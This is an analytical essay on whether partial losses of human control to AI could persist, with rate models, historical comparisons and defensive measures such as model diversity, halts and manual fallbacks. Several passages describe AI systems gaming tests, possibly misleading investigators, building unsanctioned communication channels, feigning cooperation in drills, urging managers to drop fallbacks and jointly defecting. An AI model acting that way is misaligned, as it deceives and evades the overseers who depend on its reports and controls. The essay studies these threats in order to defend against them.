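| People run some countries and AI systems run others | When one country weakens, others help it recover | The balance lasts until one country gets far enough ahead to conquer the rest |
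| A damaged society keeps functioning | After a bad harvest or an epidemic, it returns to the same standard of living | It lives on old machinery that it can't replace, and one more disaster would finish it |

Whether a partial outcome can last is partly a matter of degree, because hardly any society could survive every possible shock. It also depends on how far ahead we look. *AI Survival Stories* considers the next few thousand years, as Svarc notes in *Defending Alignment*, a commentary on the paper. A partial outcome that lasted two centuries would be short on that scale, though it would seem permanent to everyone living in it. *AI Survival Stories* also counts a drastic fall in the human population as an existential catastrophe, so some partial outcomes would themselves be catastrophes.

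### Two ways out of a partial state

Suppose a partial state turns into recovery at a rate of g per year and into total loss at a rate of h per year. If both rates are constant, the chance that the state still exists after t years is e^(−(g+h)t). On average it lasts 1/(g + h) years, and it ends in total loss with probability h/(g + h).

With g = 0.09 and h = 0.01, the state lasts 10 years on average and has a 10% chance of ending in total loss. After 30 years, there is about an 86% chance that people have recovered, a 9% chance that they have lost everything and a 5% chance that they are still in between.

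If recovery becomes impossible (g = 0) and the chance of total loss stays at 1% a year, the state lasts 100 years on average, ten times as long as before, but it can end only in total loss. The chance of this happening within a century is 63%. For the state to have a 90% chance of lasting a thousand years, the yearly risk would have to be below about 1 in 9,500.

Erosion could move a society from the first situation to the second without changing daily life. A country's AI systems might run the tax office, the courts and the power grid while its people could still take any of these back. Over the years, the officials who remember how to do the work retire, which lowers g, and more offices come to depend on the same few models, which raises h. Taxes still come in and the power stays on. The table shows what would follow if the rates stopped changing at each stage.

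| Stage | g | h | Average time until the state ends | Chance that it ends in total loss | Chance that a given year brings no change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officials can still take over | 0.09 | 0.01 | 10 years | 10% | 90% |
| Many have retired | 0.04 | 0.02 | 17 years | 33% | 94% |
| Few are left | 0.01 | 0.03 | 25 years | 75% | 96% |
| Past the point of no return | 0 | 0.04 | 25 years | 100% | 96% |

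The partly eroded state seems more durable as it gets more dangerous. At first, if it ends, it will most likely end in recovery, so as recovery becomes less likely, more years pass with neither recovery nor failure.

Faster technological change would also alter the rates. Christiano told Filan that changes which now take decades might take a couple of years, and later a couple of months. If everything happened ten times as fast, both rates would rise tenfold. A partial state with g = 0.09 and h = 0.01 would then last one year on average instead of ten, with the same 10% chance of total loss. But people's ability to organise a recovery might speed up less than the dangers. If only h rose tenfold, the chance of total loss would be 53%.

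The model treats recovery as final, but a society that recovers can lose control again. If every period of partial control carries a 10% chance of total loss, the chance of total loss over seven such periods is 52%. Nobody has measured g or h for any society that depends on AI, so we can use the model to work out what follows from a given pair of rates, but not to determine which pair is right.

### Shulman's argument that outcomes gather at the extremes

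Carl Shulman's case against lasting partial outcomes takes up a few sentences in the comments on *What failure looks like*, and he offered it as his "own sense" of the matter. A summary of the discussion, *The AI systems in part I of the story are NOT "narrow" or "non-agentic"*, credits Shulman and Christiano with this part of it. The argument has two premises:

- If people have fairly well-aligned AI, they will immediately use it to make better-aligned AI, and together they will undo most of the earlier harm.
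- If people have lost the power to undo the harm, they will go on to lose nearly all control over the future.

So we should expect either recovery or near-total loss. In the two-rate model, g is high while people have fairly aligned AI, under the premise about repair. Under the premise about lost power, h is high once g reaches zero, so the partial state is short in both cases.

Shulman gave social media that manipulates users into clicking as an example of harm that people could undo. YouTube provides some evidence for this. Its recommendation system at first maximised clicks, and the company later changed it to take account of what viewers said about the videos. But YouTube was changing its own product, and didn't need permission from its competitors or from the system itself.

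*Clarifying “What failure looks like”* (Clarke, 2020) gives three reasons why people might keep a harmful system they could still replace. An organisation that stops using the system may fall behind those that keep it. People who profit from the system may lobby against change, as Facebook did in 2019 when it spent $17 million lobbying the US government. And people may honestly disagree about whether anything is wrong, because the system improves the figures they use to judge it. For example, a police chief who gives up a biased but cheap prediction program may have to report more crime the next year, and could lose the job.

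Clarke thinks these pressures would delay a repair more than prevent it. But the delay could be long enough to matter. If the pressures cut g to 0.01 and h was 0.001, a partial state would last about 90 years on average and still end in recovery about 91% of the time. Shulman could therefore be right about where such a society ends up, even if getting there takes longer than he expects.

Clarke adds two stronger obstacles, dependence on the systems and resistance from them. The AI researcher Rohin Shah, commenting on the post, agreed that these were the main reasons to expect a permanent loss.

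Another reader of Christiano's post doubted that partly aligned AI would make the right repairs. If people ask such systems to solve alignment, the systems may aim at the wrong thing in that task too. The reader thought the plan was most likely to work if people could check the solutions the systems proposed, but in that case supervising AI would be fairly easy anyway, and people would need the plan least. The reader still tended to agree with Shulman that outcomes would end up at the extremes. If people can build a system that is somewhat smarter than they are and somewhat aligned, it might help them build a better one, and so on.

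Whether this chain of improvements reaches full alignment depends on the errors that each step adds. Suppose the first systems have 40% of the faults they could have, and each generation passes on only half of its faults to the next. With no other errors, the faults shrink towards zero, as Shulman's argument requires. But if each repair also introduces new faults equal to 5% of those possible, the total falls to 25%, then 17.5%, and eventually settles at 10%. The AI would then stay mostly aligned but stop improving, which is a lasting partial outcome. If each generation instead made its predecessor's faults worse, they would grow until little alignment was left.

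Evidence from current models is mixed on whether partly aligned AI can help with repairs. *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, an essay published in July 2026 on the blog Windows on Theory, describes these models as misaligned in many ways but not adversarial. They may cheat by solving a narrow version of a task, or break common-sense rules to finish it, but their failures are usually related to what someone asked them to do. On this view, such models could do a lot of useful repair work if people checked it carefully.

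The essay came out before the Hugging Face attack became public. The attack partly fits the essay's description, since the agents were mostly trying to pass a test. But METR's investigators relied on one of the models involved to analyse records they had no time to read themselves, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them. The reader of Christiano's post had worried about something similar.

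### Losing the power to reverse a loss

Shulman's other premise is that people who can no longer undo a loss will go on to lose nearly everything. Donald Hobson defended a similar view in a comment on Clarke's post. He argued that almost any easily measured goal leads to a world very unlike this one if AI systems pursue it hard enough. A law-enforcement system, for instance, might rewire people's brains to make them obey the law. The systems could get more from using the matter in people's bodies and homes than from anything people could offer them, and people would have no way to threaten them. Hobson therefore expected people to keep nothing in the end, though he allowed that they might survive for decades while things went wrong.

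His argument depends on the AI systems' goals and on nothing stopping them. His conclusion doesn't follow just from people being unable to reverse their losses, because keeping what remains can be much easier than regaining what was lost. Finland, for example, had permanently lost about a tenth of its territory to the Soviet Union by the end of the Second World War, but it kept the rest and has stayed independent.

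Clarke's closest historical comparison is the colonisation of New Zealand. In 1769, the Māori were the only people living there. Trade with the British made them better off at first, but tribes that didn't obtain guns suffered badly in wars against those that did. About 540 chiefs signed the Māori version of the 1840 Treaty of Waitangi, knowing that it would bring more settlers. Once well established, the British broke agreements about land, fought the Māori and confiscated much of what they owned. By 1872, the British had a great deal of influence over the country's future, and Māori values have not been an especially strong influence on it since.

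Clarke uses this history to show that a people can lose control permanently without noticing in time. The history also shows that a permanent loss can be partial. The Māori have had reserved seats in New Zealand's parliament since the 1860s, and since the 1990s the government has returned some land and paid compensation. But the settlers were human beings who lived in the same villages as the Māori and married into their families, and some believed the treaty bound them. AI systems might have no such ties to people, so the case is better evidence that partial outcomes are possible than that they are likely with AI.

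Both premises also treat the power to reverse harm as something people either have or lack, but they might have it only in some areas. For example, a country might be able to replace its school software but not its automated air defences.

Shulman himself described an exception of this kind. He imagined several closely balanced centres of power, each made up of people and AI systems. AI systems take over some of these centres before the others solve alignment. In his example, the United States and China are taken over by their own AI systems and robot armies, while Japan's stay under human control. Both kinds of state then survive because of international politics.

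In this exception, every state is at an extreme but the world as a whole is not. This could be common if takeovers happen independently. If ten countries each have an independent, even chance of keeping control, the chance that all ten keep it or all ten lose it is only about 0.2%. But if all ten rely on the same AI model and a shared flaw determines whether they keep control, they will all have the same outcome. Whether local extremes produce a global extreme therefore depends largely on how correlated the failures are.

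Christiano's comments earlier in the same discussion suggest another reason for disagreement. He expected people to solve alignment well enough, so he thought the most realistic failures were narrow misses. He said that someone who thinks things will probably go badly would instead see complete failures as the most realistic.

The share of failures that are partial could depend heavily on how well people handle AI on average. Suppose we score how well they handle it. A score below 0 means they lose nearly everything, a score above 1 means they recover fully, and a score in between means a partial loss. If scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and an average of 2, about 86% of failures (scores below 1) are partial. If the average is −1, only about 14% are. So an optimist and a pessimist can reasonably disagree about what a typical failure would look like, even if they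 agree about how AI works.

A partial outcome may not last, however. In the failure Christiano considered typical, AI systems help defend people and avoid obvious harm for a long time, but he expected even this arrangement to break down eventually.

### Balance, bargaining and trade

Countries with conflicting aims don't always destroy one another, even when one is much stronger. Deterrence is part of the reason. An attacker has to consider how its target could retaliate and whether other countries would join in. In Shulman's patchwork, a human-run country would have its own AI systems and army, so it could inflict serious losses on an attacker.

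Deterrence works only if the weaker side can do enough damage, and human-run countries might fall behind. If their economies grew by 8% a year and those of AI-run countries grew by 10%, the gap would double about every 38 years. If AI raised those rates to 80% and 100%, the gap would double in less than seven years. Nuclear weapons might still let a much poorer country protect itself, unless its rivals found a way to disable them.

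Wei Dai raised a related problem in the comments on *What failure looks like*. Human organisations become hard to coordinate as they grow, but AI systems could merge their goals or copy themselves, so AI-run companies might keep growing without this difficulty. Some governments would forbid such mergers as dangerous. Others would allow them in order to gain an advantage over their competitors, and would end up with one AI in charge of the whole economy. Dai thought that this AI could eventually overpower everyone. If he is right, a balance between human-run and AI-run countries could hold only for a time at best, because the countries that do most to keep people in charge fall behind.

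Even without a balance of power, the weaker side can keep something because both sides lose by fighting. The political scientist James Fearon explained why in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). Suppose people and AI systems dispute resources worth 100. The AI systems have a 90% chance of winning a war, and each side would lose 5 by fighting it. On average, the AI systems would end up with 85 and people with 5. Both sides would do better with any agreement that gives people more than 5 and less than 15, even though people would probably lose a war.

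Fearon also explained why sides that could both gain from an agreement sometimes fight anyway. They may misjudge each other's strength or, the bigger difficulty here, be unable to trust each other's promises. If the AI systems' chance of winning later rises to 99% and the cost of war to them falls to 1, they will expect 98 from a war and won't agree to leave people more than 2. People who see this coming might prefer to fight now, when they can still expect 5. An agreement is therefore secure only if power stops shifting or something binds the stronger side to its word. While AI is still improving quickly, it would be hard to count on power staying where it is.

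Law might help to bind both people and AI systems. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein argue that without law, people and AI systems with different goals each have a reason to disempower the other first. They propose letting AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for damages. Each side could then profit from trading with the other for years, and would lose that profit by attacking.

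Trade gives an AI system a reason not to take people's property if the profit is large enough. Suppose the system gains 5 units a year by trading with people and could gain 60 by taking everything they own. Trading is better for it if it expects trade to continue for more than 12 years. But if it learns to make better use of the land and energy that people use, those resources might be worth 600 units to it, and trade would have to continue for more than 120 years to be the better choice.

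Economists' theory of comparative advantage doesn't remove this problem. It shows that a very productive country can gain from trading with a less productive one, but it assumes that neither will take the other's land. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about the dangers of superintelligent AI, made this point in a 2024 essay, noting that the theory doesn't rule out people sending their horses to the glue factory. Hobson raises the same objection in claiming that AI systems would value the matter people use more than anything people could sell them.

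In *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), the economist Robin Hanson suggested a different reason for AI systems to respect people's rights. AI systems with different goals would need laws to keep the peace among themselves. If the same laws protected people, robbing people would weaken the protection that the AI systems relied on.

New Zealand's history counts against Hanson's argument. The government confiscated Māori land under the New Zealand Settlements Act of 1863, while settlers' own property remained secure. A legal system can protect most owners and still let them rob one group, provided its members are easy to identify. People and AI systems would be easy to tell apart. Hanson's argument would be stronger if many AI systems owned property jointly with people or acted as their agents, because a law that took property from people would then take it from those systems too.

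Existing institutions keep some powerful organisations in check even when those organisations don't aim at the general good. Amazon wants profit, but courts, competitors, employees and customers limit what it can do. However, those who apply these limits are almost all human. Christiano asked Filan to imagine a world with ten bad employees for every human. He accepted that some social arrangement might still stop the employees from getting what they wanted, but he thought it much more likely that they would get it.

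The arguments from bargaining and trade give some reason to expect partial outcomes, in which people keep a small share for as long as they have something to offer or can do damage. They give much less reason to expect that share to last, because both advantages are likely to shrink as AI improves.

### Retreat after a survivable crash

A crash could also lead people to depend less on AI, leaving them poorer but safer. Christiano wrote in *What failure looks like* that people could hardly withstand a correlated failure without a large effort to reduce their dependence on fragile machines, which might be very expensive. A crash that people survived might be the clear warning they needed before paying for that effort.

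Japan did something similar after the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011. Nuclear reactors had supplied more than a quarter of its electricity, but over the next two years the country shut all of them down. It then went almost two years without nuclear power by importing more fuel and using less electricity. This shows that a rich society can give up a technology it depends on if the shock is big enough.

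Clarke is less hopeful about such retreats. If a study showed that using electricity would make the distant future worse, he argues, people would try to modify the grid or find fault with the study, but they wouldn't give up electricity, because doing so would cause chaos and make wars more likely. Japan's case differs partly because the country had just seen a disaster and partly because it could replace nuclear power with gas and coal, whereas nothing could replace electricity. In the interview with Filan, Christiano saw the same difficulty with AI, because once AI is by far the most efficient way to get things done, people may have nothing comparable to switch to. He also thought that misaligned systems might by then control the means of switching.

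A retreat might not last, either. Japan, for example, has restarted some of its nuclear reactors since 2015. A country that gave up AI would face pressure from competitors who hadn't, and its people's memory of the crash would fade. It might then become dependent again until the next crash. Suppose this cycle takes 40 years and each crash has a 10% chance of being unrecoverable. On average, the country would go through ten crashes over about 400 years and not recover from the last, though its first 200 years might include only crashes it recovered from.

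If influence-seeking systems survived the crash, as Christiano expected, retreat would be much harder, because people couldn't just decide to stop depending on an opponent that controlled the power stations. A lasting retreat is therefore more likely after an economy-wide failure, when people could decide not to rebuild the systems that broke, than after a joint defection.

### Catastrophe as a fraction of what is lost

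Filan asked Christiano whether he defined an existential risk as something that limits humanity's prospects about as drastically as extinction would. Christiano replied that he didn't necessarily distinguish sharply between drastic and moderate losses, and often thought about the expected fraction of humanity's potential that would be lost. He guessed that the risk of failing to align AI made the future 10 or 20% worse in expectation. He called this one of the worst problems people face, because "you can't have that many 20% hits" before nothing is left. Three 20% losses would leave 51% of humanity's potential, and ten would leave 11%.

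This way of counting lets us describe an intermediate outcome without deciding whether it counts as existential. But an expected loss of 15% could mean a 15% chance of losing everything or a certain loss of 15%. Christiano's view was closer to the first. His guess already allowed for the likelihood that people would succeed at alignment. If they got it as wrong as possible, he expected a loss just short of 100%, because the result would probably be a little better than a barren Earth.

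The size of the loss also depends on what we compare it with. Clarke describes four worlds that might follow if AI systems pursued easily measured goals and people could no longer correct them:

- People gradually lose all their power and die out.
- People are free of disease and ageing, but spend their lives in addictive and unrewarding virtual worlds without understanding what goes on outside.
- People live better than they do today and have some influence, but use only 1% of the resources that humanity could have reached in space.
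- People live well, because they corrected the AI systems' goals several times before losing the ability to do so, but they still use less than they might have.

In the third of the four worlds, humanity has lost 99% of the resources it could have had, yet its people are better off than we are. This might count as a catastrophe under Ord's definition, which concerns the loss of humanity's potential, but the people living there wouldn't see it as one. Clarke thought that Christiano had something like this world in mind but didn't see why it should be the most likely of the four.

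A large share of control might also secure only a small share of what makes the future good. In a later comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, Shulman examined the idea that the value of the future is "hyper-fragile", meaning that it is the product of many factors. If there are ten factors and people get each one 80% right, the future is worth only 11% of what it could have been. Shulman pointed out that this also makes improvements less useful, because after people fix one factor, many others will still be wrong. In this example, perfecting one factor raises the total from 11% to 13%.

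If value works this way, people could keep partial control and still lose almost all the value. If value instead adds up across places or people, a patchwork in which people run a third of the world might keep about a third of the value. The dispute about whether partial outcomes can last is about control, and we could settle it without knowing how much those outcomes would be worth.

### What a long calm can show

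The accounts of slow erosion and sudden failure only partly support the conclusion that partial outcomes can't last. The argument for that conclusion is that a society can look healthy until the moment it collapses, so any partial loss of control may be just a stage on the way to a complete one.

A long calm is weak evidence of stability. Suppose a partial outcome is equally likely to have a 1% or a 0.1% yearly chance of total loss. If 50 years pass without such a loss, the probability that the lower figure is right rises only from 50% to 61%, because 50 quiet years are quite likely in both cases. If erosion is steadily raising the risk, the early years are even weaker evidence about the later ones.

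We would see the same 50 years of calm whether the state were secure or slowly eroding, so the calm is little evidence about whether it is stable.

Nor must a sudden shift go all the way. The threshold model described earlier could have only two stable states. Consider instead the rule

dx/dt = a − x(x² − b²)(x² − 1)

As before, x is near −1 when society functions and near 1 when it has collapsed, and a is the stress. With no stress, the model now has a third stable state at x = 0, which represents a partial loss. The number b, between 0 and 1, sets how far x can move from this middle state and still return to it.

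If b is 0.7, the functioning state disappears when the stress reaches about 0.057. Society then jumps from −0.88 to 0.12 and stays there, collapsing fully only if the stress then doubles. If b is 0.5, the functioning state lasts until the stress reaches 0.113, but the middle state has disappeared by then, so society jumps straight to 1.06. A slow increase in stress causes a sudden fall in both cases, so we can't tell from the suddenness alone whether the fall will stop halfway.

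Sudden failures in other models stop partway too. In the earlier banking example, the lack of lending between two groups saved five of the ten banks from a large shock, and it would have saved them no matter how quickly the failures spread.

A partial outcome is stable if it recovers from shocks, so the best evidence of stability is a record of shocks it has survived. A patchwork of human-run and AI-run countries that had kept its borders through two wars and a financial crisis would inspire much more confidence than one that had been at peace for 50 years. But that record would be only weak evidence that the patchwork could survive a larger shock, or the same shock after another 20 years of erosion.

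## What could keep failures recoverable

A partial loss of control is more likely to end in recovery if people can raise the rate of recovery (g in the earlier model) or lower the rate of total loss (h). Several general measures might do this through different mechanisms.

| Measure | Acts mainly on | Main cost or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Different models | Common cause | May mean using worse models |
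| Slack and separation | Cascade | Separate parts can't help each other |
| Automatic halts | Cascade | Can move the trouble elsewhere |
| Human skills and manual fallbacks | Loss of recovery, and indirectly joint defection | Expensive for a firm whose competitors do without them |
| Monitoring of dependence | None directly, but shows where the other measures are needed | Data are scarce |

### Why more agents don't dilute a shared fault

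In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026) argue mathematically that redundancy, detection and reversibility (the ability to undo an action) reduce the risk particular to each AI agent, but that only *structural prevention* lowers the risk all the agents share. Structural prevention means changing the system in advance, either by taking a dangerous power away from the agents or by making fewer of them depend on the same thing. Nagaraj and Lee both work in the US Federal Reserve System, but they write in their own names and call the paper preliminary.

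In their basic model, the harm done by agent k in a given period is

Lₖ = aₖJ + ξₖ

J is a shock that hits all the agents at once, aₖ is how exposed agent k is to it, and ξₖ is the harm from agent k's independent mistakes. As in the earlier variance formula, only the harm from independent mistakes averages out in a large group.

In Nagaraj and Lee's example, an agent's own mistakes cause an average harm of 0.15, and a shock that adds 1 to every agent's harm occurs in 3% of periods, so the overall average is 0.18. They also calculate the *expected shortfall*, which is the average harm over the worst 5% of periods. In a large group, the shock occurs in three-fifths of these periods, so the expected shortfall is 0.15 + 0.6, or 0.75. It stays at 0.75 as more agents join, whereas without the shock it would fall towards 0.15.

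A second version covers irreversible harm, such as deleting the only copy of a hospital's records. An exposed agent does this harm with a probability of 50% during a shock and 1% otherwise. Let e be the share of agents that are exposed and c the strength of prevention, from 0 to 1. The expected shortfall for a large group is

0.01 + 0.294e(1 − c)

With every agent exposed and no prevention, this is 0.304. Either halving the exposed share or adding prevention of strength one half lowers it to 0.157. Detection doesn't appear in the formula because Nagaraj and Lee assume that reviewers act only after an irreversible action, so this part of their conclusion follows from the assumption. They count a compulsory human sign-off before the action as prevention. In practice, holding large payments for an hour gives a bank time to catch a mistaken one, whereas a review the next morning comes too late.

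All the numbers in the paper are illustrative. They are meant to show how the model behaves and aren't estimates from any real market or group of agents. The frequency of shared shocks is especially hard to estimate because the whole record may contain only one, or none. The paper therefore helps identify which kinds of measures could work, but not how much protection they would give.

### Using different models

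Nagaraj and Lee recommend limiting how many organisations depend on any single *foundation model*, a general-purpose model that companies use to build many products. Suppose 100 services use one model, and a fault stops them all on 0.1% of days, or about once every three years. If half of the services switch to a second model with equally frequent but independent faults, all 100 will stop together only about once in 2,700 years, but one half or the other will stop about every 16 months.

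The average amount of disruption is the same as before, but half the services still work during almost every failure, so people can use them to help repair the rest. The partial failures could also warn people of the risk of a more serious one.

This gain depends on the faults being independent. If half of each model's faults also affect the other model, all 100 services will stop about every five and a half years. Sharing a provider didn't predict correlation in Ross and colleagues' trading test, so buying from several companies may add little independence. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2025) record a workshop concern that similar models "even across different vendors" could make correlated errors. Customers who want independence would have to test which models fail on the same cases.

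Firms that switch models might also have to accept a worse one, since the most accurate models tend to share more errors. A firm that switches makes more everyday mistakes, while much of the benefit goes to others, who are less likely to face a total failure. One compromise is to use the best model for ordinary work and keep a different one ready. This helps if the main model stops working, but it helps less if the main model gives plausible wrong answers that nobody notices.

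Even different models could fail together if they copy one another. Nagaraj and Lee consider agents that share no model but each add a fraction λ of their peers' average harm to their own. If the harm from their independent mistakes averages 0.15, the group's average harm is 0.15/(1 − λ). If λ rises from 0.1 in calm times to 0.6 in a crisis, the group's average harm rises from 0.17 to 0.38.

Nobody has tested whether agents copy one another more under stress. Nagaraj and Lee cite a 2025 experiment by Hansen and Lee that gave language models a herding test first run on finance professionals. The models followed their own information 61 to 97% of the time, compared with 46 to 51% for the professionals. But when the experimenters told them to maximise profit, the models began to follow the crowd where doing so paid. How much agents copy one another may therefore depend partly on the instructions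 companies give them.

### Slack and separation

Slack gives people time to repair a fault before it spreads, and separation limits how far it spreads. In another of Nagaraj and Lee's examples, each compromised agent compromises two others on average. In a large population, an outbreak that takes hold then reaches about 80% of the agents. If the operator divides the agents into 16 isolated groups, an outbreak that takes hold in one group reaches about 5% of all agents.

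An attacker who starts an outbreak in all 16 groups can still reach 80%, much as the simultaneous attacks in Kasirzadeh's 2040 scenario get around separation.

The groups also have to be separated along every route by which a problem can spread. Suppose a compromised agent passes the problem to 0.8 others on average through shared passwords and software, which is too few for a large outbreak. If it also persuades an average of 0.4 others through messages, the total is 1.2, and an outbreak can reach 31% of the agents. This assumes that an agent persuaded to do harm spreads the problem as effectively as one that has been hacked. In July 2026, OpenAI intended its agents to be isolated, but the agents set up a message board. A diagram of how agents are supposed to communicate is therefore weak evidence that they are separate.

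Separation also prevents the parts from helping each other. In the earlier banking example, splitting the banks into two groups led to more defaults after the smaller shock. Engineers might get some of the benefits of both connection and separation by keeping links open in ordinary times and cutting them in an emergency, if they can recognise the emergency quickly enough.

### Automatic halts

Stock exchanges use automatic halts, called *circuit breakers*, to interrupt a cascade and give people time to check what is happening. In 2010, a five-second pause helped end the fall in E-Mini prices.

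Other halts have worked badly. In January 2016, China introduced a rule that paused trading for 15 minutes if an index of large companies moved by 5%, and closed the market for the day if it moved by 7%. On two of the first four trading days, the index fell 5%, trading paused, and within minutes of reopening the fall reached 7%. Investors may have hurried to sell before the market closed. Regulators then suspended the rule. In the United States, exchanges halted trading in individual shares and funds more than 1,200 times on 24 August 2015. The halts spread some of the disruption by making it harder to price funds that held the halted shares.

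Halting AI systems could cause similar problems. If thousands of companies set their agents to stop under the same conditions, the halt itself becomes a shared cause of failure. Stopping also has to be safe. A trading program can usually stop without hurting anyone, but software that runs a power grid needs someone or something to take over.

A more selective halt makes an agent wait for human approval before a risky action. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates national financial authorities, recommended this in October 2026. In its final guidance, the board said firms should set risk-based triggers for when an agent must ask, according to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*. Requiring approval counts as prevention in Nagaraj and Lee's sense, because the check comes before the harm.

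In a crisis, however, many agents may ask for approval at once. Nagaraj and Lee describe this with an index that subtracts the harm people can stop from the harm agents could do. In their example, the index is 0.3 − 1.5 = −1.2 in calm conditions, so reviewers have plenty of spare capacity. In a crisis, agents can do more harm while overloaded reviewers stop less of it, and the index rises to 2.2 − 0.6 = 1.6. A company that tested its approval process only in calm conditions would miss this. Any company using such a process would also have to decide what happens to requests nobody answers. Letting a request expire is safer for a payment than for an urgent medical order.

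### Keeping people able to take over

Manual fallbacks can keep a failure from becoming permanent, though they don't prevent it. They need trained staff and tools that work without the failed system. Staff have reason to practise working without AI, because there is evidence that people do somewhat worse without it soon after using it, though nobody knows whether the loss lasts. Keeping fallbacks for everything would give up much of the benefit of automation, so it makes sense to start with water, power, food, payments and emergency care.

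Companies may keep too few fallbacks because some of the benefit goes to others. Suppose a fallback costs a company $1 million a year, and there is a 1% chance each year of a failure in which it would save the company $40 million and everyone else $80 million. On average, the fallback saves the company $0.4 million a year, which is less than it costs, but it saves society as a whole $1.2 million. Nagaraj and Lee similarly conclude that organisations whose failures can spread to others invest too little in prevention, and that the shortfall is larger for those whose failures would spread further.

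A law that requires every competitor to keep a fallback would stop them from undercutting one another, at least within one country. Competition between countries is harder to address. The FSB's final report warns that not adopting AI carries risks such as "reduced competitiveness", as quoted in PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026). That warning is reasonable for a single bank, but Kulveit and colleagues expect the same competitive pressure to erode human oversight.

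### Monitoring dependence

Kasirzadeh proposes combining two kinds of oversight. A network of bodies would address accumulative risks, with each body monitoring one sector and sharing data about how problems combine, much as financial regulators watch for risks to the whole system. Central bodies would address decisive risks by overseeing advanced AI through controls like those on nuclear weapons, with international monitoring, strict development rules and coordinated emergency responses.

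The division may be less clear in practice. A hospital regulator could discover that hospitals have no manual fallback, but might not know that banks and power companies use the same model. So even dependence that builds up slowly needs some central monitoring. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) make a related point in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, a study that Microsoft helped to fund. Regulators usually hold the firm that uses a system responsible, but the developer or companies in between have much of the knowledge about its faults. Reed and colleagues want regulation to cover this whole supply chain, and think that supervising firms after the event becomes ineffective when AI acts autonomously.

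Financial authorities have begun to do some of this monitoring. In April 2025, the Bank of England's *Financial stability in focus: artificial intelligence in the financial system* warned that weaknesses in widely used models could make many firms misjudge the same risks. The Bank's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* found that firms had not yet adopted advanced AI in a way that threatened the whole financial system. The committee added that risks were likely to increase, perhaps rapidly, and asked for more work on AI agents in payments and financial markets.

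Britain also has a scheme for regulating *critical third parties*, outside suppliers whose failure could threaten the financial system. In April, a Labour politician complained that these powers were "sitting unused" (Bruce, 2026, *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system*). A Treasury minister said the government expected to choose the first suppliers that year, but wouldn't say which firms it was considering.

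Internationally, the FSB (2025) found that monitoring was still at an early stage, partly because authorities lacked data and common definitions. It identified indicators of how critical a supplier is, how easily firms could replace it and how concentrated the market is. It also said that dependence on outside suppliers and correlations between markets were particularly hard to monitor. The FSB's draft *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) includes concentration and business continuity among 12 recommended practices, but describes these as a "menu" and not an international standard, so they don't limit how many firms can rely on one model.

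Kasirzadeh considers the objection that accumulating harms are too complex to track. She replies that their complexity is a reason to build better monitoring. Her reply shows why monitoring would be useful, but not that it would work.

Nagaraj and Lee suggest a way for authorities to check whether their monitoring misses anything important. They could estimate the risk from how the systems are built, then see how well the indicators they monitor predict that estimate. In a simulated example, the indicators explained 95% of the variation in risk when they captured everything important, but only 53% when a hidden factor was also at work. Poor predictions would suggest that the authorities were missing something, such as a supplier that nobody had listed.

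Monitoring protects people only if someone acts on the results. One way to ensure this is to agree on the response in advance. For example, a regulator could forbid a water company from automating more of its work unless it had passed a drill in manual operation within the past year.

### What insurers could do

Insurers have their own reason to track shared dependence, because one event could cause many claims at once. They call this *accumulation risk*. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1% yearly chance of a $1 million loss. If the losses are independent, the insurer pays about $10 million a year and rarely more than $20 million. If they all come from one shared fault, the insurer usually pays nothing, but about once a century it owes $1 billion.

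Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) report in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* that more than 80% of deployments use models from three providers. Most of insurers' exposure to AI agents is in existing policies that neither mention nor price it, and some insurers have begun to exclude AI losses. Trout, who works for an AI underwriting company, and his co-authors want insurers to track how much of their business depends on the most advanced AI and to model possible catastrophes. They also advise insurers to exclude risks they can't yet insure, such as losses from a model provider's failure.

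Such exclusions could keep insurers solvent, but they would leave businesses without cover for the correlated failures discussed here. An insurer that would have to pay for these failures has a reason to charge less to a company with a tested fallback or an independent model, and the exclusions would remove that reason. In the earlier example, a discount of just over $0.6 million a year would make the fallback worthwhile for the company.

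Insurers could also make a crisis worse by suddenly withdrawing cover. Trout and colleagues warn that, in the worst case, a disaster that caused about $100 billion in direct damage could cost several trillion dollars in lost output if it set off a slowdown and insurers then pulled out. They compare this to the collapse of terrorism insurance after the attacks of 11 September 2001, which froze construction and grounded aircraft. They suggest that governments may have to share the largest risks.

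### Systems that act strategically

Unlike a software bug, an influence-seeking system might change its behavior because engineers have prepared for it. Nagaraj and Lee find that an attacker with a fixed amount of effort responds to better detection by concentrating on irreversible harm. They have cyberattackers in mind, but an influence-seeking system could do the same. It could also cooperate in every drill, advise managers that manual fallbacks are a waste of money, and wait for the last trained staff to retire.

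Some of the measures could still make joint defection less attractive. In the earlier example, the system would defect if it had at least a 20% chance of success. Manual fallbacks that halved the value of a successful defection would raise that threshold to 40%.

Using different models might also help, because a system can predict the choices of its own copies more easily than those of unrelated systems. This works only if the models have different goals, which the studies of shared errors didn't measure. Keeping systems separate makes it harder for them to coordinate by message, but a war or blackout could still prompt them all to defect at the same moment. A shutdown works only if people control the switch without relying on the systems they want to stop.

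Building fallbacks late could provoke a defection. An AI system that expects people to regain the ability to manage without it might defect before they finish, just as a country may attack a rival that is growing stronger. It is therefore safer to keep skills and manual controls from the start than to rebuild them after years of dependence. Early on, people can still recover and the systems have little to gain by defecting.
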